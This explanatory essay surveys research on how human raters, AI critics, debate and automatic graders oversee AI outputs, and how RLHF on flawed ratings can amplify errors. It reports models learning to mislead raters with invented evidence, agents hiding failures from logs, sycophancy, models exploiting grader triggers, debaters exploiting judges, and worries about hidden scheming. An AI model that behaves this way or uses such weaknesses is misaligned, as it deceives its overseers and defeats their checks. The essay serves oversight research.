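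Leike's argument works if people can check a large share of useful research and discard the rest, though he doesn't expect the method to scale indefinitely. It also requires a model to point out the flaws that matter and people to recognise them once it does. This would fail for an obfuscated argument, where a false conclusion rests on so many steps that nobody can find the bad one. Wentworth's argument needs only one serious flaw, but critics, tests and a policy of rejecting unclear work must all fail to expose it.

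Leike's bug example also covers only part of a rater's job. Confirming a reported bug is much easier than confirming that no others remain, and anyone who approves the hospital's booking program is relying on it having no serious bugs left. Leike himself lists exceptions, such as code that might be malicious and that nobody can safely run. Rewriting that code could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* adds that selecting research because it looks good to reviewers also selects research that fools them.

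There is evidence on at least five conditions that could make a particular output uncheckable. Examining these conditions is more useful than asking how common uncheckable outputs will be, because everyday examples can't settle that question.

### What matters is missing from the output

A reviewer can check a stated claim, but has to know what belongs in a paper to notice that something is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to eleven AI systems. The first batch of errors was too easy, so Litvak made harder ones by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The best system, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

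Litvak had removed from one paper the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. If a team runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, using the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. None of the systems mentioned this possibility.

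The study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show that experts with AI help would have missed these errors. A checklist of what a paper should contain might catch many of them. Litvak believes a careful reviewer would have asked about unreported measures. But the reviewer would still need the researchers' records to confirm the answer. Similarly, if an AI agent runs an experiment 20 times and writes up only one run, an expert needs the logs to find out. If the expert sees only the write-up, training the agent on their ratings could reward the omission.

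AI reviewers can also create extra work for the expert. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and caught 71 planted errors. Some of the other comments were probably right, since the papers also had unplanted flaws, but Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

### Nobody suspects the flaw

An error can also go uncorrected for decades in a widely cited paper. In 1985 Jean Tirole, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, published a paper on asset bubbles that other researchers have cited more than 2,000 times. One of its results was wrong, but the economists Pham and Toda published a counterexample only about 40 years later. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), Toda then tested whether AI systems could find the error.

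None did so unprompted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash called the proof sound, offered a new justification each time Toda challenged the weak step, and changed its verdict only after Toda uploaded the published correction. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro first called the result correct, though it noted a gap elsewhere in the proof. When Toda asked why the interest rate must settle at a particular level if one quantity falls towards zero, ChatGPT correctly replied that the step did not follow. After several more prompts, it produced a valid counterexample, different from the published one, with a complete proof.

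Toda knew exactly what to challenge in Gemini's answers. An economist with only a vague doubt might have accepted one of them, since they all sounded plausible. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration*, found the same limit when they tried AI on eight research problems in statistics. A short hint often led a model to a correct proof, but a person could give a useful correction only after working out what had gone wrong.

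But Toda's abstract overstates how much help the models needed. It reports that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance, yet ChatGPT Pro found the flaws in two other papers on the first prompt, which named only the result to check. Corrections to both papers were already public, so they may have been in its training data. Ten reviewers and advisers assessed one of those papers before publication, and as far as Toda can tell, none of them read the proof. Toda concludes that a competent person with a leading model would probably do better than a typical referee.

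Better models may help more with this condition than with the other four. The flaw stays hidden only if the expert and the assistant both fail to question the same step, and someone could instruct a model to look for errors in every step of a proof, whether or not anyone doubts it.

### Experts disagree about what is right

Experts sometimes reach different verdicts even when they can see everything relevant. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm, after a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales.

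The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC = variation between replies / (variation between replies + variation between raters + leftover error)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 if the raters agree on every reply's score and 0 if their scores carry no information about how the replies differ. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' ICC was 0.269 for all factors together and at most 0.295 for any single factor. It was lowest, at 0.087, for "boundaries", which measured how clearly a reply acknowledged an AI's limits.

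Averaging the scores of k raters raises the reliability to k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC). The average of three psychiatrists' scores for boundaries therefore has a reliability of only 0.22, and it would take about 16 psychiatrists to reach 0.60, where "good" reliability begins. Adding psychiatrists would make the average more stable but would not resolve this disagreement. One psychiatrist gave high marks only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that the second psychiatrist gave a 4 for boundaries, the first gave 163 a 2, and the average of those two scores, 3, matches neither standard.

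These low ICCs probably exaggerate the disagreement, because the ICC also falls when outputs are similar in quality and raters have less real variation to detect. Each score was typically only about half a point from the raters' average for that reply. The study had only three raters, so it can't show how psychiatrists in general would divide. Still, the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where mistakes could do great harm.

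The psychiatrists worked without AI, and it's unclear how much an assistant could have helped them. It could point out that a reply lacks a disclaimer, but it couldn't settle whether the reply needs one. Some of their other disagreements were partly factual. A study that followed real users might eventually show who was right about how likely a reply is to cause harm. But more evidence may not resolve a disagreement about what role an AI should play in a person's care, and there may be no single reference answer to verify against.

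### The assistant makes the same mistakes

An assistant can help an expert catch an error only if it detects something the evaluated model missed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) argues that similarity between capable models makes them less useful for overseeing one another.

Peer review provides some evidence of such similarity. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. But two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Adding AI reviewers to a panel would therefore contribute fewer new points than adding people. The study's design may explain some of the overlap, since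 the AI reviewers ran in the same software and could each make at most five criticisms per paper.

Litvak's results suggest that different models miss some of the same errors, but not all. The best system missed 29 of the 100 planted errors, and the other ten systems caught 22 of those. If the top systems from the five suppliers had missed errors independently, all five would have missed only about two of the same errors, but all eleven systems missed seven. Some errors are evidently harder for every model, and adding more models helps least with those.

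Shared mistakes can mislead an expert even when each piece of work looks sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. All ten might rest on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose an expert initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false and the papers are worthless, the probability is about 5%, which is fifty times higher. Checking each paper's calculations would not reveal a flaw in the theory, and an AI assistant trained on the same data may rely on the same theory.

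### Only the model has the knowledge

Even an assistant that has noticed a problem may not report it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes the difficulty of getting a model to report what it knows. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through cameras, but a thief could tamper with a camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after the theft. The AI may be able to predict both the theft and the tampering, so its owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

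The obvious approach is to train the AI to answer such questions, using cases where people know the answer. Two strategies would do equally well in this training. The AI could report what it has worked out about the diamond, or it could predict what a person watching the cameras would believe and report that. The answers differ only when the person is fooled. In those cases nobody can supply the correct label, and if people supply the wrong one, training favours the answer that matches their belief.

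An assistant that learned to give answers people would accept, rather than correct ones, could pass every test its developers were able to grade. When a case fooled the expert, the assistant would agree with the expert's mistake, and the expert would probably become more confident. This could happen without the model aiming to deceive, because training rewarded answers that people accepted.

Leike's 2022 essay offers some reassurance. Researchers at OpenAI compared how well a model could detect flaws in an answer, when trained specifically to do so, with how well it described flaws in written critiques. A large gap would suggest that the model could detect flaws it left out of its critiques. Leike reports that the gap was surprisingly small, and that his team struggled to produce a clear example of this problem even on tasks designed for it. But the gap did not shrink as models got bigger.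 The test also requires flaws that someone has already labelled, so it can't measure whether a model detects flaws that people have missed. The models tested were also far weaker than today's.

We might be able to check some of this knowledge by its results. Litvak suggests that medicine could one day replace the single blood-sugar threshold for diabetes with a calculation over dozens of biological measurements. A doctor might not understand why the calculation recommended a treatment, but a trial could still show whether patients who received it did better. Similarly, the vault's owners could send someone in to look. The problem is most serious when nobody can observe the result, or when waiting for it is too dangerous.

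### How far does machine-checked proof help?

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that no person could follow. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The program applies fixed rules, so how convincing the proof sounds does not affect the result, and it does not tend to miss the same errors as a language model. It would have rejected the unsupported step in Tirole's proof even if no economist had suspected it.

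Toda cites 2026 work by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which language models paired with proof checkers solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

The computer's check guarantees that the theorem follows, but people still have to read what the theorem says. For example, if a model proves a theorem about how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it, a reader might wrongly think the computer had checked a result about a fluid with no outside force acting on it.

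People also have to work out what a theorem implies. On November 30, Anthropic published machine-checked results about lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. The main result was a new quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Lean could confirm the proofs, but it could not determine whether governments and companies needed to replace their encryption. A panel of cryptographers considered that question and found that the algorithm did not break the two main American standards, but they expected the attack to improve (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026).

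A formal statement can differ from what its author meant in less visible ways. Sun and colleagues found that models working on long informal proofs tended to add convenient assumptions or change what they were proving. A proof checker would reject an unproved assumption in the middle of a derivation, but it would accept the proof if the model made that assumption a condition of the theorem. An expert would then have to notice that the theorem had become weaker. In an extreme case, the conditions contradict each other, so the theorem is true but never applies.

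For mathematicians, reading a theorem's statement is usually much less work than reading its proof, but this advantage can disappear in software. In the discussion under his post, Wentworth argues that writing a formal specification for a program can take as much work as writing the program. The hospital could obtain a proof that its software never deletes a confirmed appointment, but the proof would be of little use if the software failed to confirm appointments and nobody had thought to include that requirement in the specification.

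### Work that no program can check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear tests of success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The difficult ones are those that people systematically misjudge. In AI safety, they include deciding whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use, combining many related findings into one estimate of risk, and choosing which research to pursue. A computer can check the code and statistics for all of these, but the final judgement can't be stated formally. Carlsmith similarly expects conceptual safety research to be harder to evaluate than experimental work, which resembles ordinary science.

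In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike acknowledges that Anthropic's researchers made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing on them for much of 2025. He remains optimistic because developers need only an AI researcher about as capable as themselves, whose work they could still read and understand. They don't need to oversee a superintelligence directly. They could also measure progress in other ways, such as having one AI model try to provoke another into misbehaving and scoring the results.

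His argument is strongest for work that human experts could have done themselves. It is weaker for judging whether the scores are a good guide to how a more capable model will behave, since that is itself a hard fuzzy task. Scientists have often made mistakes in such judgements and later corrected them. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory went against it. But a wrong judgement that an AI model is safe may come to light only after the developer has released the model, when the mistake could be much harder to correct.

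## What happens when a model is trained on unreliable ratings?

Raters usually have to rate an output even when they can't tell whether it is right, and a developer may then train a model on those ratings. If a rater approves a wrong output, the reward model used in RLHF learns to give higher scores to the features that set that output apart, such as a confident tone or a quoted statistic. The original model then learns to produce more outputs with those features.

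*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time would approve it, and how high it scores in training. Developers want correct outputs, but training raises the score, which only approximates that person's approval.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model writes 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a rater approves all the right ones. Working alone, the rater rejects 8 of the wrong ones, so 12 wrong outputs earn reward. With an AI assistant, the rater rejects only 4, so 16 wrong outputs earn reward. These numbers are invented, but the drop in rejections is only slightly steeper than the drop in corrections with Shi and colleagues' candidate list.

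The effect on the model depends on whether the approved errors have anything in common. Suppose they don't, and chance decides which errors the rater misses. A right output then always earns reward, while a wrong one earns it 60% of the time if the rater works alone and 80% of the time with the assistant. The difference between right and wrong outputs is the signal that training can use:

J = 1 − (share of wrong outputs approved) − (share of right outputs rejected)

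Here J is 0.4 without the assistant and 0.2 with it. Training pushes the model towards right answers in both cases, but half as strongly with the assistant. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, describes a theoretical analysis of such random errors. The analysis predicts that the model learns more slowly as J shrinks, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative.

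Now suppose that the errors the rater misses all come with a persuasive explanation, and that training eliminates the errors the rater catches. The ratio of persuasive errors to right answers stays the same if both earn the same reward, and rises if the errors earn more.

| Invented example | Rater alone | Rater with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that earn reward | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
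| Share wrong after training, if these errors earn the same as right answers | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Share wrong, if training doubles them relative to right answers | 23.1% | 28.6% |
| Share wrong, if training quadruples them | 37.5% | 44.4% |

In the first case, the model improves despite the bad ratings, as its error rate falls below its original 20%. In the other two cases it gets worse, and the rater would not notice. Working alone, the rater approved 92 of the original 100 outputs and would approve all 100 after training, even though 37.5% of them would be wrong.

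Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of growth happens. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour. In an idealised version of RLHF:

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. If persuasive errors earn d more reward than right answers, training multiplies the ratio of persuasive errors to right answers by e^(βd). Doubling β squares that factor, so the doubling in the table would become a quadrupling. A behaviour becomes more common when outputs that show it have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than those that don't. Training can therefore amplify a bias only if the ratings already contain it and the original model shows the behaviour at least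 occasionally.

### Random and systematic errors in experiments

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by training small models to add and subtract long decimals, using an automatic checker with deliberate faults to decide which answers earned reward. When the checker made moderate numbers of random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as with an accurate checker. When it approved any answer containing the word "Certainly", one model's accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When it approved any answer containing "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write something that looked like a program and make up its result.

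The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm the trained model. One faulty checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. Another accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but it led to worse models. If human ratings work the same way, a developer who compares two kinds of AI assistance only by how many errors raters make could choose the more harmful one.

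These experiments had no human raters, so applying their results to people is an inference. But human mistakes often have a pattern. Casper and colleagues note that different raters can make the same mistakes, for instance because their instructions lead them to prefer evasive answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model will probably learn a bias that raters share, and that collecting more data doesn't reliably remove it. An assistant that shows every rater the same mistaken explanation would add another shared bias.

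A developer might not notice that the ratings are unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public collection of human preferences after swapping some of the labels, so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.9 points. Swapping about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers, although halving the gap took about twice as many swaps with a larger model. When half the labels were swapped, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking at random, but the chosen answers' reward scores still rose as the number of answers increased.

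It also mattered which labels were wrong. Swapping 30% of the labels did little harm to the reward model when those labels were for the clearest comparisons, but made it nearly useless when they were for the closest ones. Raters probably also want help most, and are easiest to sway, on close comparisons.

### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Wen and colleagues tested this concern with human evaluators in 2024. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. Thirty-five people hired through a freelancing site had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a story question was correct, and could see the model's answer and argument. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

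The researchers used two reward models for the stories, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they imitated hurried raters by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. The table compares the raters' judgements of outputs from before and after training.

| | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
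|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs approved (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs became barely more accurate, and raters became more confident in the wrong ones. They more often gave 100% confidence to wrong answers on the stories and 75% to wrong programs. The payment scheme discouraged them from answering 50%, so these figures aren't true probabilities.

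Before training, the story model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which wrong programs now often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official ones and was easier to recognise as wrong. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

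Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models had no access to the stories, so they couldn't assess whether an answer was correct. The model in training received only the opening of each story. In more than 86% of cases, the opening didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly but could still learn to write answers that sounded correct.

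Chandna and colleagues repeated the story training with the general reward model, gave both models the full text, and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full text but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human ratings. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but did not rerun that experiment.

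Wen's team replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long source either. The original paper did not mention this choice and presented the set-up as standard practice. The story results are therefore weak evidence about what RLHF normally does. They are more relevant to outputs that nobody can verify, because a reward model without the story is much like a rater who can't check an answer. The programming results are less compromised, but they come from one small model and ten raters.

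*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports results consistent with the original claim. In its experiments, models earned reward only for changing a receiver's belief. When the receiver was stubborn, the number of claims a model made up rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. However, this reward explicitly favoured persuasion, whereas developers who use RLHF are trying to reward good answers.

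Wen's raters had no AI assistant, so any claim about how one would have changed the results is also an inference. An assistant that checked quotations against the story could have exposed much of the invented evidence, and training would then have stopped rewarding it. But the model would still be rewarded for errors that both the rater and the assistant missed, and it could learn to make more of them.

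### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that a related problem can arise even when raters reason well. They assumed that raters see only part of what a model did, form a belief about the rest, and tend to prefer the outcome they believe is better.

In an example with invented values, an AI agent installs software and a rater judges its work from the log. A visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −10 because the user doesn't know to fix it, and doing nothing is worth 0. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it did nothing. The rater therefore values an empty log at 0.2 × (−10) = −2, which is better than −5, so training teaches the agent to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that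 the agent gets higher ratings than a reference agent and makes the rater overestimate its work more than the reference agent does.

Now suppose a different program prints nothing when it installs successfully, and a silent success is worth 10. A suspicious rater thinks there is only a 20% chance that silence means success, so they value the silent log at 2. The agent could instead print a long log that proves the installation worked, but the rater would have to read it, which lowers the value to 9. Training favours the long log because the rater values it more, even though the silent success is actually worth more. This is called overjustification, where the agent does worse work so that the rater underestimates it less.

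Their theorem compares the agent that ratings favour most with the agent that is truly best. If neither is best by the other's standard, the favoured agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple arithmetic. On average:

rating = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The favoured agent has a higher rating but a lower true value, so the rater must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and it doesn't predict how large or common the problem will be.

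An AI assistant that found the hidden error would remove the incentive to hide it. But if the assistant persuaded the rater that a silent log was probably harmless, lowering the rater's estimate of the chance of a hidden failure from 20% to 5%, the rating for hiding the error would rise from −2 to −0.5.

A developer could try to correct for what raters don't see. In small simulations with an artificial rater, Lang and colleagues found that this correction produced the best behaviour in three of four cases. But the correction requires knowing what raters believe about what they can't see, and sometimes the ratings don't contain enough information to recover what people want.

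### Do automatic graders solve the problem?

Much training no longer relies on a person approving each output. Gupta and Joshi report that most open reasoning models now learn from automatic checks, which compare an answer with a reference or run a program against tests. Developers are also extending this approach to medicine and writing, where an AI judge scores outputs against a rubric, or list of criteria. A fluent explanation doesn't change the result of an automatic test, so using these tests removes one way for assisted raters' mistakes to reach a model.

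These graders also make mistakes. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of the answers an automatic checker had rejected were correct, and had often been rejected because they used a different format. In another study, researchers looked for loopholes in the tests of a popular coding benchmark. For 28.5% of the tasks they sampled, they found a patch that passed the tests even though it was known to be wrong. AI judges can be easier to exploit. One model trained against such a judge learned to answer with little more than the words "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to approve.

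Training doesn't always amplify these mistakes. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied programming tests that let some wrong programs through. They reported that these gaps inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on new problems, and that the model did not exploit them more over 800 training steps. A grader's mistakes do the most harm when the model can learn what triggers them and repeat it.

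People still decide much of what these graders reward. Human experts wrote the official tests in Wen's programming task, and someone has to decide what a rubric should include. A better AI judge can apply a rubric more accurately, but that doesn't improve the rubric. In one medical study in the survey, a strong judge did not get steadily worse at crediting the rubric's criteria during training. But when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts. Models can also write tests, but in one study 61.9% of the tests they wrote to repair faulty ones were also defective.

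Occasional accurate checks can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate checker on every tenth training step, the models that had stalled mostly recovered. The models that had collapsed needed it on every second step. Most models kept using the trigger even when their answers were right. This remedy requires correct judgements, which people and their AI assistants may be unable to supply on the hardest outputs.

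## Do AI critics and debates restore reliable judgement?

Researchers have tried to make human ratings more reliable with critics, which are models that point out flaws in an output, and debates, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Both should help raters who would miss a flaw on their own but recognise it once a model points it out.

### How to train a critic

The simplest way to train a critic is to have it imitate people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people criticise summaries and trained an OpenAI model to write similar criticisms. Raters then looked for flaws in new summaries, alone or with up to eight of the model's criticisms. With the criticisms, they found about 50% more flaws in about the same time.

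Raters who accepted false criticisms would also seem to find more flaws. To check for this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw and record what it was. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with suggestions and 27% without. The summary writers considered 71% of the raters' criticisms valid with suggestions and 73% without, so the additional criticisms were about as likely to be valid as the rest.

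The model's criticisms helped less when raters had to choose the better of two answers, which is the usual task in RLHF. Criticisms written by people improved the raters' accuracy, but the model's criticisms produced only a small gain that could have been due to chance. The reference answer in this test came from five unaided raters, so it would not have reflected any flaw that most of them overlooked.

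Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic for computer code. People who can't find a bug can't tell whether a critique has missed it, so the researchers needed code with known bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, wrote down what they had done, and checked that an existing critic sometimes missed each one. They then ranked several critiques of the code, and the researchers used these rankings as the human feedback.

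CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced fuller critiques than contractors working alone. Compared with CriticGPT alone, they found no more real bugs, but they reported fewer nonexistent ones and made fewer trivial complaints. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they may have caught few of the bugs it missed.

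CriticGPT also criticised some of the answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When contractors reviewed these answers with the critiques, they agreed that 24% had a substantial problem. Without critiques, second raters marked down 6% of "flawless" answers as heavily. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Contractors may also have accepted some of its criticisms too readily.

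### Why finding more flaws means inventing more

Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 possible critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best ratings, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug. A cautious critic finds 12 of these bugs and reports a nonexistent bug in 8 of the 80 sound programs, while an eager critic finds 16 and reports a nonexistent bug in 24. A rater who always believes the critic will make 16 mistakes with the cautious one and 28 with the eager one. But if approving a broken program is five times as harmful as rejecting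 a sound one, the eager critic leads to slightly less harm (44 units compared with 48). If the rater can also dismiss half of the nonexistent bugs without dismissing any real ones, the harm falls to 32 with the eager critic and 44 with the cautious one.

A critic that readily reports problems is therefore most useful when raters can check its criticisms. The contractors could run the code, and the programs were short. A false criticism of a legal argument may be as hard to check as the argument itself. McAleese and colleagues did not test critics on bugs spread across many parts of a large program, or whether training on the assisted ratings produced a better model. They also warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into ratings.

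### How a debate could help

If a rater can't tell whether a critique is right, a second model could argue against it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models that know more than their judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that the method works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In that case, a judge could decide correctly without being able to solve the problem. Suppose one model defends the hospital's repaired booking program and another attacks it. The attacker claims that the program fails when two appointments start at the same time. The defender replies that line 140 prevents this, and the attacker answers that line 140 runs too late. The judge now only has to decide whether line 140 runs too late. In a longer argument, each exchange could halve the part in dispute, so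 ten exchanges could narrow 1,000 steps down to one. If debates always exposed false claims this way, models trained to win them would do best by telling the truth.

### Why debate experiments disagree

Most debate experiments with human judges have used long stories from the QuALITY dataset. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with a story and showed some of them human-written arguments for two possible answers. The team's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added rebuttals and allowed up to five minutes.

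Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, who saw only the passages the debaters chose to quote. Some debaters were people, many from a university debate team, and others were copies of GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a similar design with AI debaters and selected the most persuasive of 16 possible arguments at each turn. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid no text but asked about little-known scientific and technical developments.

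| Experiment | Judges | What judges lacked | Baseline | Accuracy, baseline → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 online workers | Time to read the story | Quotations without arguments | No improvement |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | Time to read the story | Quotations without arguments | 74.8% → 72.2% (not significant) |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Students and researchers | The story | One advocate | 74% → 84% |
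| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Students and researchers | The story | One advocate | 80% → 78% (not significant) |
| Khan and colleagues | Trained raters | The story | One advocate | 78% → 88% |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), tasks with no hidden text | AI models | Ability | Answering directly | No consistent improvement |
| Carro and colleagues | Online participants | Specialist knowledge | Their own earlier answers | 41.3% → 57.6% |

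The "one advocate" baseline is ordinary consultancy, with an advocate who is wrong half the time.

The results differ partly because the judges started with different evidence. Parrish and colleagues' baseline judges already had quotations supporting both answers and could search the story. The arguments were the only new material, and they did not help. Without help, Khan and colleagues' judges saw only the question and the two answers, and they scored 60%. One advocate raised this to 78% by supplying quotations from the story. Debate raised it to 88%, so the opponent accounts for only 10 of the 28 points that debate added.

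Even those 10 points may come more from hearing both sides than from rebuttal. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) compared these effects using an AI judge. On harder questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one advocate, 62.0% with separate arguments for both answers, and 65.7% when the debaters could answer each other. On easier questions, rebuttal made almost no difference.

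The debaters' skill also mattered. Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters kept repeating quotations and rarely answered their opponents. They were also poor at arguing for wrong answers. When GPT-4 argued alone for a wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the lone advocate was a person. Debate may therefore have shown no benefit with GPT-4 because a single GPT-4 advocate seldom misled judges.

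Khan and colleagues found a related pattern with AI judges. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard only one advocate. The debate result is encouraging because RLHF also favours outputs that persuade raters. However, choosing the best of 16 arguments optimises for persuasiveness much less strongly than training does. Carro and colleagues describe two later experiments that trained debaters. In one, models became less likely to exploit their grader, but in the other, debaters working on mathematics learned to exploit the judge.

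The comparison with one advocate also makes debate look too good, because open consultancy, where the model picks its own answer, is much harder to beat. If a model were right 90% of the time, a judge who accepted all its answers would be more accurate than the debate judges in both the Michael and Khan experiments. Debate could still be worth using if it let judges catch some of the 10% of answers that were wrong, but neither experiment measured this.

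Debate made judges' confidence more reliable. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges had an average calibration error of 11 points after human debates and 17 points with one human advocate. But when judges were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right only 88% of the time. In 38% of the debates they judged incorrectly, they had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in about a third they had stopped too early. Requiring another round before a verdict could prevent some of these errors. In 46% of the incorrectly judged debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a better debater might have found.

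### Debates about what judges already believe

The judges in the story experiments had little reason to favour either answer. Carro and colleagues instead chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a related statement. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, whereas the accuracy of people who questioned a single advocate fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

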